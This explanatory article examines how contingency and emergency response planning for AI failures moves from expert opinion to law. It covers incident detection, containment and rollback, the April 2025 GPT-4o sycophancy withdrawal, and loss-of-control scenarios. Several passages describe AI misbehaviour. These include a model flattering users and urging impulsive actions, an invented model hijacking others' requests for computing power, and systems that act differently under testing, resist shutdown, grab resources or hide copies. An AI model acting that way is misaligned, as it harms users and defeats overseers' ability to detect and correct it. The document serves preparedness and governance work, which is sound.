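# Accepted good practice in AI development: contingency planning, and why it is widely endorsed and rarely enforced

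## From a shared opinion to a binding duty

Accepted good practice in AI development consists of the safety measures that most developers and outside experts say developers should take, whether or not anyone requires them. These include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and planning for contingencies. A contingency plan, also called an emergency response plan, sets out in advance the triggers, roles and actions for a possible failure, so that when a model starts doing harm, staff already know who may restrict it and how. Accepted practice is for a developer to have such a plan and rehearse it.

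Hardly anyone in the field disputes that sentence, but how much a company is obliged to do depends on whether it is an expert's opinion, the company's own promise or a condition for operating.

### The basic terms

A model is a trained AI program that takes an input, such as a typed question, and produces an output. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI companies, sets more precise thresholds. Under this law, a model counts as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

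Deployment means making a model available to outsiders. The California definition excludes a company's own use of the model and third-party access mainly for developing or evaluating it. A model can therefore be in use throughout a company, and going wrong there, without counting as deployed.

A safety framework is a company's published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. It constrains the company mostly through thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the company must do something different. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model's ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people who have only basic technical training.

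A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. A binding duty is a requirement that an outside body can enforce by checking compliance and punishing breaches. The body needs access to evidence to establish a breach, and the power to impose penalties so that its findings have consequences.

### One sentence in six forms

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey of 51 experts. Respondents rated the statement that AI labs "should have and practice implementing an emergency response plan", which might include switching systems off or restricting access. Their average answer was 1.6 on a scale from −2 to 2. These were anonymous opinions, and the survey did not bind any company to act on them.

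Unlike a shared opinion, a company statement is a promise by a particular party. In an earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed itself to "developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios" and said, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." Outsiders can later ask whether it did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies on their escalation procedures and gave this passage 50 per cent, partly because "we will develop" is only a plan to create procedures later.

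Sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the same pledge in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set out "explicit processes they intend to follow" if a model reaches their thresholds, and to assign roles and sufficient resources. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, whereas neither the survey nor Anthropic's statement had a deadline. The commitments are explicitly voluntary, though, and carry no penalty.

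The newest pledge, a White House accord of 29 September 2026, also carries no penalty for breaking it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the leaders who signed it promised to bring in an external auditor, an organisation outside the company that examines whether its safety measures exist and work. President Trump fairly described the accord as "morally binding".

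A procedure in a safety framework differs from a promise because the company claims to have it already. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it "maintains" an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Under the plan, staff decide whether an event counts as an incident, assess its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams then contain the problem and look for its root cause. The framework describes the plan but does not publish it, and its account of incident response gives no time limit for taking a model offline.

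xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) is looser still. If leaving a system running would materially and unjustifiably raise a risk, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". It also "may" revoke the accounts involved and "may" hold a post-mortem. A company that only *may* do something can leave it undone and still have followed its procedure to the letter.

A legal duty adds a financial penalty for breaking the promise. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten topics, including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". If it departs from its own framework, only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to a materially false statement about compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This is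 a real gain, because a developer now risks a penalty if it claims to maintain a plan that does not exist.

The company still decides what goes into the plan. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company that writes "may" into its framework has therefore committed to very little. The law also defines critical safety incidents narrowly, so a model that only wrecks a customer's database doesn't count. The definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

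As the recommendation moved from expert survey to statute, it lost the part about practising the plan. The experts endorsed both having a plan and practising it, and Anthropic's earlier statement included exercises. The Seoul pledge, the incident sections of the OpenAI and xAI frameworks, and California's ten topics do not mention drills. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular tabletop simulations because staff forget emergency protocols they never use.

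The last form, a licence condition, is a requirement that a company must meet before it may begin or continue an activity. Under all the other forms, the company can go ahead and explain itself afterwards, if at all. The nearest working example involving AI is American medical-device regulation, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares with five other ways of governing AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises AI-based devices before they reach the market, and it can order recalls or withdraw the authorisation. For devices that will keep changing after approval, it also has a tool that resembles a contingency plan, in which the agency and the manufacturer agree in advance which modifications are acceptable and which trigger a new review.

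Rost also points to a weakness in the FDA's system. Once a device is on the market, the agency relies heavily on manufacturers to report their own problems. A licence for contingency planning would soon have the same weakness, because a plan becomes outdated as staff leave and models change, and a check at release would not detect that.

### Five questions

Whether anyone can enforce a practice depends on exactly what must be done, who must do it, by when, who can check, and what happens if it isn't done.

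The table applies them to the weakest version of the sentence, California's version and the strongest possible version. The last column is a hypothetical example; no regulator has issued such a condition for frontier models.

| Question | Survey opinion | SB 53 | Imagined licence condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly must happen? | "Have and practice" a plan, contents open | Publish an approach to critical safety incidents and follow it | A written plan for withdrawing the model, and a drill in which staff carried it out |
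| Who must do it? | "AGI labs" | Developers above the computing and revenue limits | The company that wants to deploy |
| By when? | No date | At all times, with a review every year | Before deployment, with a drill less than a year old |
| Who can check? | Nobody | The public can read the framework and employees can report breaches, but nobody inspects the plan routinely | An inspector who sees the plan and the record of the drill |
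| What follows from failure? | Nothing | Up to $1 million per violation | No permission to deploy |

The survey opinion fails on nearly every row of the table, as *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* acknowledges. The statements gave no dates, so some respondents may have read "should" as "now" and others as "as we approach AGI". There was also no public information at the time on whether the labs had emergency plans, so outsiders could not have compared the opinion with what the labs were doing.

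California's law specifies who must act and the penalty for not complying, but it is vague about what they must do. A prosecutor might therefore find it easier to show that a company has no framework than to show that its framework is bad.

The vagueness is avoidable. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates governments on how well they could respond to AI incidents, breaks the same idea into yes-or-no items that an outsider could check: whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether exercises with AI scenarios have taken place since 2024, and whether reviews of past incidents exist. A regulator could apply the same items to a company. The items don't measure quality, so an easy exercise counts as much as a hard one. The five questions have the same limit, because they establish only whether someone can enforce a practice. A developer could satisfy all five with a plan that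 fails in an emergency.

Rost applies a related test from political theory, taken from the scholar Mark Bovens. Under this test, accountability exists where outsiders can observe a company's conduct (information), the company must justify itself before a competent body (debate), and that body can impose consequences (judgment). Information and judgment correspond to the last two rows of the table. The table has no equivalent for debate, which requires someone to defend the plan out loud. In Rost's assessment, the voluntary commitments of frontier developers meet none of the three conditions. The ratings are one analyst's, but the documents themselves offer little support for a more favorable assessment on this point.

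### Where good practice stops

People who agree that developers should prepare for failure often disagree sharply about three stronger demands. Prior approval means a company can't release a model until an outside body agrees. A capability limit forbids models above a certain level, however well the company has prepared. A power to halt releases lets an authority order a model off the market. Contingency planning alone includes none of these, because it leaves every decision with the company.

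The 2023 survey shows this difference. Experts gave the emergency plan a score of 1.6, but notifying a government before deployment, which is much less demanding than getting its approval, scored only 0.9. Avoiding the release of models far more capable than any existing one scored 0.6.

Two existing arrangements are weaker than they appear. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but this gives no one outside the company the power to halt a model, because the company sets the threshold, does the assessment and draws the conclusion. The US government has been working on a way to vet frontier models before release, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that participation is voluntary, which means that release does not require approval, and that the White House has no plans to publish the framework.

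Few institutions have real power over releases. Rost finds that under the voluntary commitments no institution can compel a frontier developer to modify, delay or withdraw a model. The European Union's AI Act provides for withdrawing systems that break its rules, but it depends on national authorities, most of which lack the capacity to do so. Some reformers propose a middle course. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, urges OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and "externally enforceable". This would leave OpenAI's framework in place and let outsiders hold the company to it.

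Making emergency plans a licence condition requires a licensing system, and a licence is a form of prior approval. Someone can therefore endorse the sentence about emergency plans and, without contradiction, oppose its strongest form, the licence condition. Much of the apparent consensus on contingency planning does not extend to requiring prior approval.

### How practice is supposed to become law

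The 2023 survey paper sets out the usual account of how a practice moves from opinion to duty as a simple model with four steps. Companies experiment with different ways of governing themselves. Best practices emerge from these experiments. Standard-setting bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, draw on those practices. Lawmakers then codify the standards. The paper adds that in reality the steps often run in parallel.

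Safety frameworks followed this pattern for a while. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a first company tried it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. California's legislature cited company frameworks in SB 53, finding that the major developers had already made them "an industry best practice" but that not all of these developers reported consistently enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the other laws that built on company frameworks.

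Standards, the third step, lagged behind the others. European standards bodies have repeatedly missed their dates for the technical standards under the AI Act, and the backstop deadlines now run to late 2027. For emergencies, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that existing models of incident response do not fit frontier AI. There are established procedures for data leaks, but largely not for model theft or misaligned behaviour. The paper calls for standardised playbooks, tested in operation. The third step should have produced roughly these playbooks before the fourth began.

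Laws have also started to shape company policies. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". But there are few settled standards for incident response, so each company still has to decide exactly what it must do.

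## What a contingency plan for AI failure contains

Incident response has few settled standards, so a developer writing a contingency plan has to borrow from researchers. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, provides an early and detailed template. A deployment correction is any restriction that a developer places on a model after release, from blocking one user to switching the model off for everyone.

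The paper starts from the premise that testing before release will miss things. A model may behave well only during testing, or it may become dangerous later because people find new uses for it. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of prompts users may send per hour. That change alone makes autonomous agents built on the model practical for the first time, and some of them run a destabilisation campaign against a small country's government. Testers could easily have passed the model, because the model itself has not changed.

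O'Brien and colleagues modelled their process on the US government's guide to handling computer security incidents. Staff first list the possible failures, then set triggers, watch for them, put someone in charge, contain the harm, notify those affected, restore service and review what happened. They rehearse all of this beforehand.

### The GPT-4o withdrawal of April 2025

OpenAI had to go through most of these steps in less than a week in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

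According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly fixed much of the problem. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, replacing the deployed model with an earlier version, which took around 24 hours. On Tuesday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow later that day (The Decoder, 2025).

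Some users therefore had the faulty model for about five days. The service had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). The failure was relatively easy to reverse because OpenAI controlled access to the model and had a previous version to restore, and the model did nothing to resist.

### Scenarios and triggers

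Planning begins with what staff and outside experts know about the model's abilities, its users and past incidents. It should produce a list of specific failures, each with a prepared response. A frontier developer's list needs at least these entries:

- A model behaves worse after an update, as GPT-4o did.
- Someone misuses a model that is working as designed, for example to write malware.
- Someone steals the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and can then run a copy.
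- An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, acts outside its permissions, as agents did in several incidents of 2026.
- People lose control of a model, so that they can no longer constrain what it does.

No single response will cover all these failures. Rolling back to an earlier version fixes a bad update but does nothing about a stolen copy of the model, and blocking an account stops one person's misuse but not a fault that affects everybody. Because the list will also be incomplete, O'Brien and colleagues want staff to train for failures that nobody has identified, using general severity levels, temporary restrictions to apply during an investigation, and a clear idea of whom to call.

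Each scenario then needs a trigger, an observation that obliges staff to act. In the paper's example for biological weapons, the trigger is demonstrable evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism by the same methods. Staff then hold an emergency meeting and decide to move most users to the previous generation of the model, while safety-critical customers on an allowlist keep their access. This is a good trigger because two employees looking at the same evidence would probably agree on whether it had been met.

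A contingency plan needs a trigger for acting on each scenario it lists. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, but none of the company's release tests measured it.

A numerical trigger can fire well after a failure begins, as another of the paper's invented cases shows, perhaps unintentionally. A faulty model starts giving answers unrelated to users' requests, and the service shuts down automatically for most customers once users mark 3 per cent of responses as unsatisfactory. But only about a tenth of the bad answers reach a person who could complain, because the rest go to other software. Even if every such person complains, the trigger fires only when about 30 per cent of all answers are bad, which takes roughly two hours in the story. Whoever sets a threshold therefore has to estimate how bad the failure will be by the time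 the company's measurements reach it.

### Detection

Monitoring draws on logs, automated scans of inputs and outputs, repeated tests of the deployed model, complaints, news coverage and reports from outside researchers. Staff have to separate real incidents from false alarms and from approved activity that looks suspicious, such as a security test. When they confirm an incident, they should also estimate its severity.

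This is hard because harmful interactions are rare. Suppose a service handles 100 million interactions a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful interactions a day. A monitor that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless interactions will also raise about 100,000 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. People who review alarms like these soon stop treating them as emergencies, which security teams call alert fatigue.

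O'Brien and colleagues suggest grading both alerts and responses. A weak signal can trigger a limited measure, such as filtering certain outputs, while a shutdown requires much stronger evidence. This helps more with frequent, minor problems than against a patient attacker who spreads suspicious actions over weeks so that no single one stands out.

Detection can also fail when the developer already has the evidence. Before the GPT-4o release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it. In its review, the company called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over such qualitative warnings, even when the numbers look good.

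### Who may give the order

A confirmed incident should go to an incident commander, a named person with the authority to direct the response, who should then give an order. The usual danger is delay, because the commander may be asleep or may have the title without the power to take a profitable product offline.

The story of the model that gives unrelated answers also deals with this. The answers are unrelated because one copy of the model, which a user has asked to develop an antiviral drug, has been hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power. By five in the morning the security team on duty has worked out that something is badly wrong, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader checks the plan and orders an emergency shutdown without asking anyone, which is possible only because somebody senior agreed to it in advance.

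The authority to stop a model can also be given to staff further down the organization. On Toyota's production lines, any worker can halt production by pulling the Andon cord, and Amazon gave its customer service agents a similar power to pull defective products from sale. Letting more people stop a model makes it less likely that a real emergency goes unanswered, but it also leads to more needless shutdowns. O'Brien and colleagues decline to recommend a particular split of authority, but they are firmer about speed. If a model is about to output instructions for making a pathogen, software has to block it automatically, because a human decision would come too late and nobody can recall the text once a user has it.

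### Containment

The commander can choose among several kinds of restriction. O'Brien and colleagues sort them into five groups:

- restrictions on users, such as blocking some accounts or admitting only approved ones
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour
- restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering outputs or limiting how far an agent may act on its own
- restrictions on use, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on connecting the model to other software
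- shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting the power or destroying the model

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up to that work, describes these as a spectrum of measures that developers can combine. It stresses that the measures depend on continuous logging and on thresholds set beforehand.

In general the commander should pick the narrowest restriction that stops the harm, because narrow ones disrupt fewer people. But a narrow restriction requires knowing whom or what to restrict, and a company that can't tell which users an order covers has little choice but to cut off everyone. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled all access (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). *AI Company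 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls for establishing their users' nationality.

Rollback works only if the earlier version is free of the fault, so it won't fix a problem in something the versions share. In the antiviral story, the developer also keeps older models offline until it has checked whether they would do the same thing.

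Containment only stops the harm from spreading. Repair comes afterwards and can take far longer, because engineers have to change the model, show that the fault is gone and check that they have not introduced another. OpenAI's change to the system prompt on Sunday night was a quick, partial containment that gave the company time to carry out the rollback.

### What delay costs

The harm done before a plan takes effect can be estimated with a simple formula:

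harmful interactions = interactions per day × share that are harmful × (days to detect + days to decide + days to act)

The imaginary service has 1,000 harmful interactions a day. Suppose staff need three days to detect the fault, half a day to decide what to do and one day to roll the model back. That adds up to 4.5 days and 4,500 harmful interactions. The table shows the effect of different improvements.

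| Change to the response | Harmful interactions | Avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 | – |
| Detect the fault 1.5 days sooner | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Roll back in 12 hours instead of 24 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Decide at once | 4,000 | 500 |
| On detection, apply a quick fix that halves the harmful share | 3,750 | 750 |

Earlier detection reduces harm the most here because detection takes up most of the time. The GPT-4o timetable was similar: two to three days of monitoring, less than a day between the diagnosis and the start of the rollback, and a day for the rollback. OpenAI's review doesn't count the harmful conversations, so the formula can't give a total for that case. The formula still suggests that a test for sycophancy would have spared users more harmful conversations than a faster rollback would have.

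The formula assumes that traffic and the harmful share stay constant, but a release usually reaches users in stages, and misuse can grow as word spreads. It also gives every harmful interaction equal weight. That is tolerable for flattery, but if the harm is a working recipe for a pathogen, the first case may matter more than the next 4,499, and the only useful response is to stop the answer before it leaves the system.

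### Notification, recovery and review

Once containment is under way, the company has to notify those who depend on the model, so it needs an up-to-date list of who they are and what they use it for. O'Brien and colleagues propose contacting safety-critical customers first, such as the makers of mental health apps, then other businesses, then individual subscribers. The safety-critical customers should already have a fallback, whether an older model, conventional software or human staff, and the company tells them to switch to it. The company also needs to give early notice to government agencies if the incident could affect public safety, and to rival developers whose models may share the flaw.

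This step fails when the company doesn't know who its users are, which is common when other firms have built products on the model. It can also fail because the company tells users too little. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively, and its release notes lacked detail about the changes. It has since promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

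Before restoring service, a company needs a repaired model and evidence that the repair works, preferably from outside testers as well as its own. It then decides whether to put the model back or retire it. The company is under pressure to hurry, because customers are complaining and their contracts may guarantee a minimum amount of uptime. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing exceptions into those contracts in advance, so that a developer doesn't have to choose between breaching an agreement and redeploying a dangerous model. They also want companies to settle beforehand what refunds they would owe, since not knowing the amount is another reason to hesitate before taking a model offline.

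The company then reviews what caused the failure and, separately, why it didn't catch the problem. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes probably caused the failure by weakening the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. OpenAI missed the problem because it had no release test for sycophancy and trusted favourable ratings over its testers' unease. Fixing only the cause would have left the company no better at catching the next behavioural fault. As a result of the review, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and began treating behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

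### Rehearsal

A drill rehearses the plan, either on paper or on live systems. In a paper drill, often called a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented emergency. In Day After AGI, a series run by the American research organisation RAND, participants act out a meeting of senior US national security officials who must recommend a response to a sudden development in advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, another research group, held two tabletop exercises on loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which describes those exercises, reports a gap in knowledge about what such an event could entail.

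Exercises like these are good at exposing confusion over who decides and whom to call, but they can't show whether the rollback works. To test that, staff have to perform a rollback on the real system or a faithful copy, and time it. A live drill may reveal that the old version no longer runs on current hardware, or that a large customer's software breaks when the model changes. Live drills take engineering time and risk some disruption, which is presumably why they are the easiest part of a plan to put off.

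If staff know the date and scenario in advance, the company learns how fast they can act, but even a live drill will reveal very little about how fast they would notice a real failure.

### A checklist of five elements

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies about parts of such a plan, specifically which of five elements of an emergency response capability each had put in place.

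| Element | What the company must have | What it could still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The ability to return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, with a successful test in the past year | An earlier version without the fault |
| Restriction | The ability to tighten safeguards or remove capabilities such as web browsing worldwide, with a successful test in the past year | Knowledge of which capability is doing the harm |
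| Drill | At least one full live drill or simulation in the past year | A difficult scenario |
| Written plan | A documented plan with a trigger, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster | A trigger that fires early enough |
| Government contacts | A 24-hour communication protocol and named contacts at the relevant agencies for particular risks, such as biological or cyber | An agency that is ready to act |

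An outsider could check most of these by asking for the test log, the roster or the phone number, just as they could check the yes-or-no items for rating governments. The rollback and restriction tests must also cover models in use inside the company, which California's definition of deployment leaves out.

The 12-hour limit is demanding. The GPT-4o rollback, which OpenAI cited when it answered this question, took about twice as long. OpenAI went slowly to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults, and a company that rushes to meet a deadline could cause a second incident.

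The largest omission from the checklist's five elements is how quickly a company notices that something is wrong, which in the worked example matters three times as much as halving the rollback time. The checklist also omits fallbacks for customers, the conditions for restoring service and the review afterwards.

### Copies out of reach and customers who depend on the model

Rollback works for a hosted model because users send their requests to servers that the developer or its partners control. When engineers replace the model there, everyone gets the replacement. Once a developer has published the weights, or a thief has taken them, other people can run the model on their own machines. The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone install it. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their framework for this reason and call the restrictions "largely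 unenforceable" for such models.

For such models, most of the plan has to be carried out before anything goes wrong. A developer can decide not to release the weights, guard them closely, and let automated systems cut a connection when someone starts copying them. It also needs to know which business partners hold copies. After a theft, it can do little more than warn others and limit the damage, which might extend to other companies. In another of the paper's cases, someone leaks a company's most powerful model, and people use it to devise attacks on the safety filters of a second company's hosted model. The second company can't recall the leaked model, so it has to withdraw its own.

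The obstacle to withdrawing a hosted model is the disruption it causes, which grows with use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that hardly anyone had come to depend on either. They expected companies to become less willing to withdraw models once other businesses had built on them. An outage breaks some customers' products and gives them a reason to switch to a competitor, and in a few industries it could lead to deaths.

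The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a recent example of a model shutdown. According to the Future of Life Institute, the government's order came within days of Fable 5's public release. Three days after the shutdown, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts were demanding the order's reversal. On 1 July, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that access was back. Because the government imposed this shutdown, it is weak evidence of how a company would carry out its own plan, but it does show how fast opposition can form, even when the model is days old and the stated reason is national security.

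Fallbacks reduce the disruption from withdrawing a model but do not eliminate it, and they are unsuitable for some uses. For a decision such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to limit the model's involvement from the start than to plan for its withdrawal.

### When control itself fails

All the steps so far assume that the model will stay where it is while staff deal with it, which no longer holds once they lose control of it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), identifies weaknesses in how the usual plan handles detection, escalation and containment. Detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. No clear thresholds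 define when a loss of control incident should set off an emergency response. Containment may fail if the system has already gained control of significant resources. The report recommends that developers define escalation procedures, exercise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures, and that governments consider mandatory incident reporting.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer something closer to a set of thresholds, adapted from the way intelligence agencies warn of attacks. Their seven indicators include deception, resistance to shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Warning levels run from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers have seen the behaviour only in experiments. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 4 includes widespread incidents, measurable harm or at least three indicators in a single case. At level 5, corrective measures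 no longer work.

A developer could use these levels as triggers, but it would have to decide what action to take at each one, and act early enough. A plan that reserves shutdown for level 5 may be too late, since by definition shutdown may not work at that level. Level 2 is a more sensible place for the first serious restrictions, although this would mean some false alarms.

The evaluation group Apollo Research puts more weight on what a system can access. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) drew 12 concrete scenarios from the literature and sorted them by how much harm they would do and how hard they would be to stop. They distinguish three categories. Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control can still be contained, possibly at great cost. Strict loss of control ends in human extinction. Including these labels in a plan makes staff less likely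 to overreact to a disobedient agent or underestimate a growing catastrophe.

Since nobody can yet say reliably which capabilities lead to loss of control, companies are advised to work on three things they can change today: where a system operates, what tools and resources it has, and what it has permission to do with them. An agent should get only the permissions its task requires. Limiting permissions is mainly a way to prevent failures, but it also makes them easier to respond to. A company that keeps a record of each agent's permissions knows what to revoke, and an agent that could only read a database leaves less to repair than one that could delete it.

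Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, also explains why plans would remain necessary even if researchers learned to give AI systems the right goals. It argues that economic pressure will push companies to give capable systems wider access, until a single malfunction could start a disaster. Because no complex technology has ever been free of unknown faults, society would indefinitely have to keep such a malfunction from escalating, partly through emergency plans that are "easy-to-enact". This is a persuasive case for having plans, but it is less help in deciding how much to spend on them, because the report does not estimate how likely any of this is.

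*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers only the most extreme failures, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It separates accidents, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases in which an AI system deliberately works against its operators. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people install beforehand and can reset quickly, like trading halts on stock exchanges. An AI system working against its operators adapts to whatever responders do, so responders need a planned series of increasingly drastic steps that people authorise one at a time. These range from isolating particular systems, through shutting down networks, to cutting off power on a scale that would itself be catastrophic.

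Responders may not know which kind of incident they are facing, because a fault can look much the same either way in the first hour. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. A cautious developer would probably let the circuit breakers act first, since they work without a diagnosis, and use the time to diagnose the incident.

His other main point is that responders should eliminate the threat after containing a system and before restoring service, because lifting the restrictions any earlier recreates the conditions in which the incident began. This was easy after the GPT-4o rollback, as the faulty version was no longer in use. It would be harder if a system had hidden dormant copies of itself on other machines, because responders might never be certain that they had found them all.

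Gruetzemacher also argues for preparing society to withstand the response, with more reliable food and medicine supplies and backup power. Officials are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they expect the harm it causes to be manageable. By the same reasoning, a company is more likely to shut down its AI system if its customers have working fallbacks.

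## What experts agree on, and what their agreement measures

The main evidence that experts endorse emergency plans is the survey in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, the first systematic attempt to find out which safety practices the field agrees on. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The survey's "AGI labs" are the companies trying to build it, plus Microsoft and Meta. In April and May 2023 the researchers invited 92 experts from these companies, universities and civil society. The 51 who replied rated up to 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2).

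Most respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 practices, the exception being notifying other labs before deployment. On average, 85.2 per cent somewhat or strongly agreed with each practice. For seven practices, agreement reached 98 per cent, which in a sample this size means all but one person. These seven included assessing a model's risks before deployment, testing it for dangerous capabilities and commissioning outside audits.

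Support for the emergency response plan was high even by these standards. Of the 51 respondents, 36 strongly agreed that labs should have and practise one, 13 somewhat agreed, one was neutral and one somewhat disagreed. Total agreement was 96.1 per cent, and the average score of 1.65 tied for thirteenth place. Company staff gave it an average of 1.68 and everyone else 1.59, so support was no lower among the people whose employers would have to write and rehearse the plan.

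The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement. Respondents could recognise a sensible idea in that time, but could not work out what adopting it would require. They also did not have to choose between practices, and when the researchers asked what was missing, they suggested another 50.

### Were company staff really keener?

Across all the statements, average agreement was 1.54 among company staff, 1.36 among civil society and 1.16 among academics. *New Survey*, a summary of the results by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, concludes that the experts closest to the technology agree most. This is surprising, since the practices would slow down their work.

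The finding is weak, though. The significance test treated every rating as a separate observation, but each person supplied dozens of ratings, so a few sceptical academics could account for much of the gap. The paper also reports averages for each statement, and the mean of those averages is nearly the same for company staff (1.42) as for everyone else (1.39).

### Does support fall when a practice constrains companies?

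The two lowest scores in the ranking went to notifying other labs and to avoiding jumps in capability, which means not releasing models far more capable than any existing one. This could be read as a sign that experts stop endorsing safety practices when those practices constrain a company. The table gives average ratings for some of the statements that bear on this.

| Practice | All respondents | Company staff | Everyone else |
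|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit of a model before deployment | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Emergency response plan | 1.65 | 1.68 | 1.59 |
| Pausing development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 1.61 | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| Registering large training runs with a state body | 1.06 | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Company-wide risk management framework | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.24 |
| Notifying a state body before deployment | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.23 |
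| Letting other labs' researchers examine a model | 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.25 |
| Avoiding jumps in capability | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The survey results don't fit the simple version of the theory. Pausing development is probably the most expensive item in the table, yet it scored almost as high as the emergency plan. A risk management framework constrains a company far less, but it scored only 1.00, and a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know". Notifying other labs came last mainly because 29 per cent of respondents were neutral and 16 per cent didn't know. Only 13 per cent disagreed.

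Company staff were less supportive than other respondents of pausing development and of telling the state what they were doing, but more supportive of letting other labs examine their models. Perhaps they accept constraints from their peers more readily than from governments. But they were also more supportive of avoiding capability jumps, which would constrain them considerably, and none of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant. The researchers didn't ask respondents for their reasons, or how burdensome they thought each practice would be. No respondent reported working in government, so the survey can't show whether officials want these notifications.

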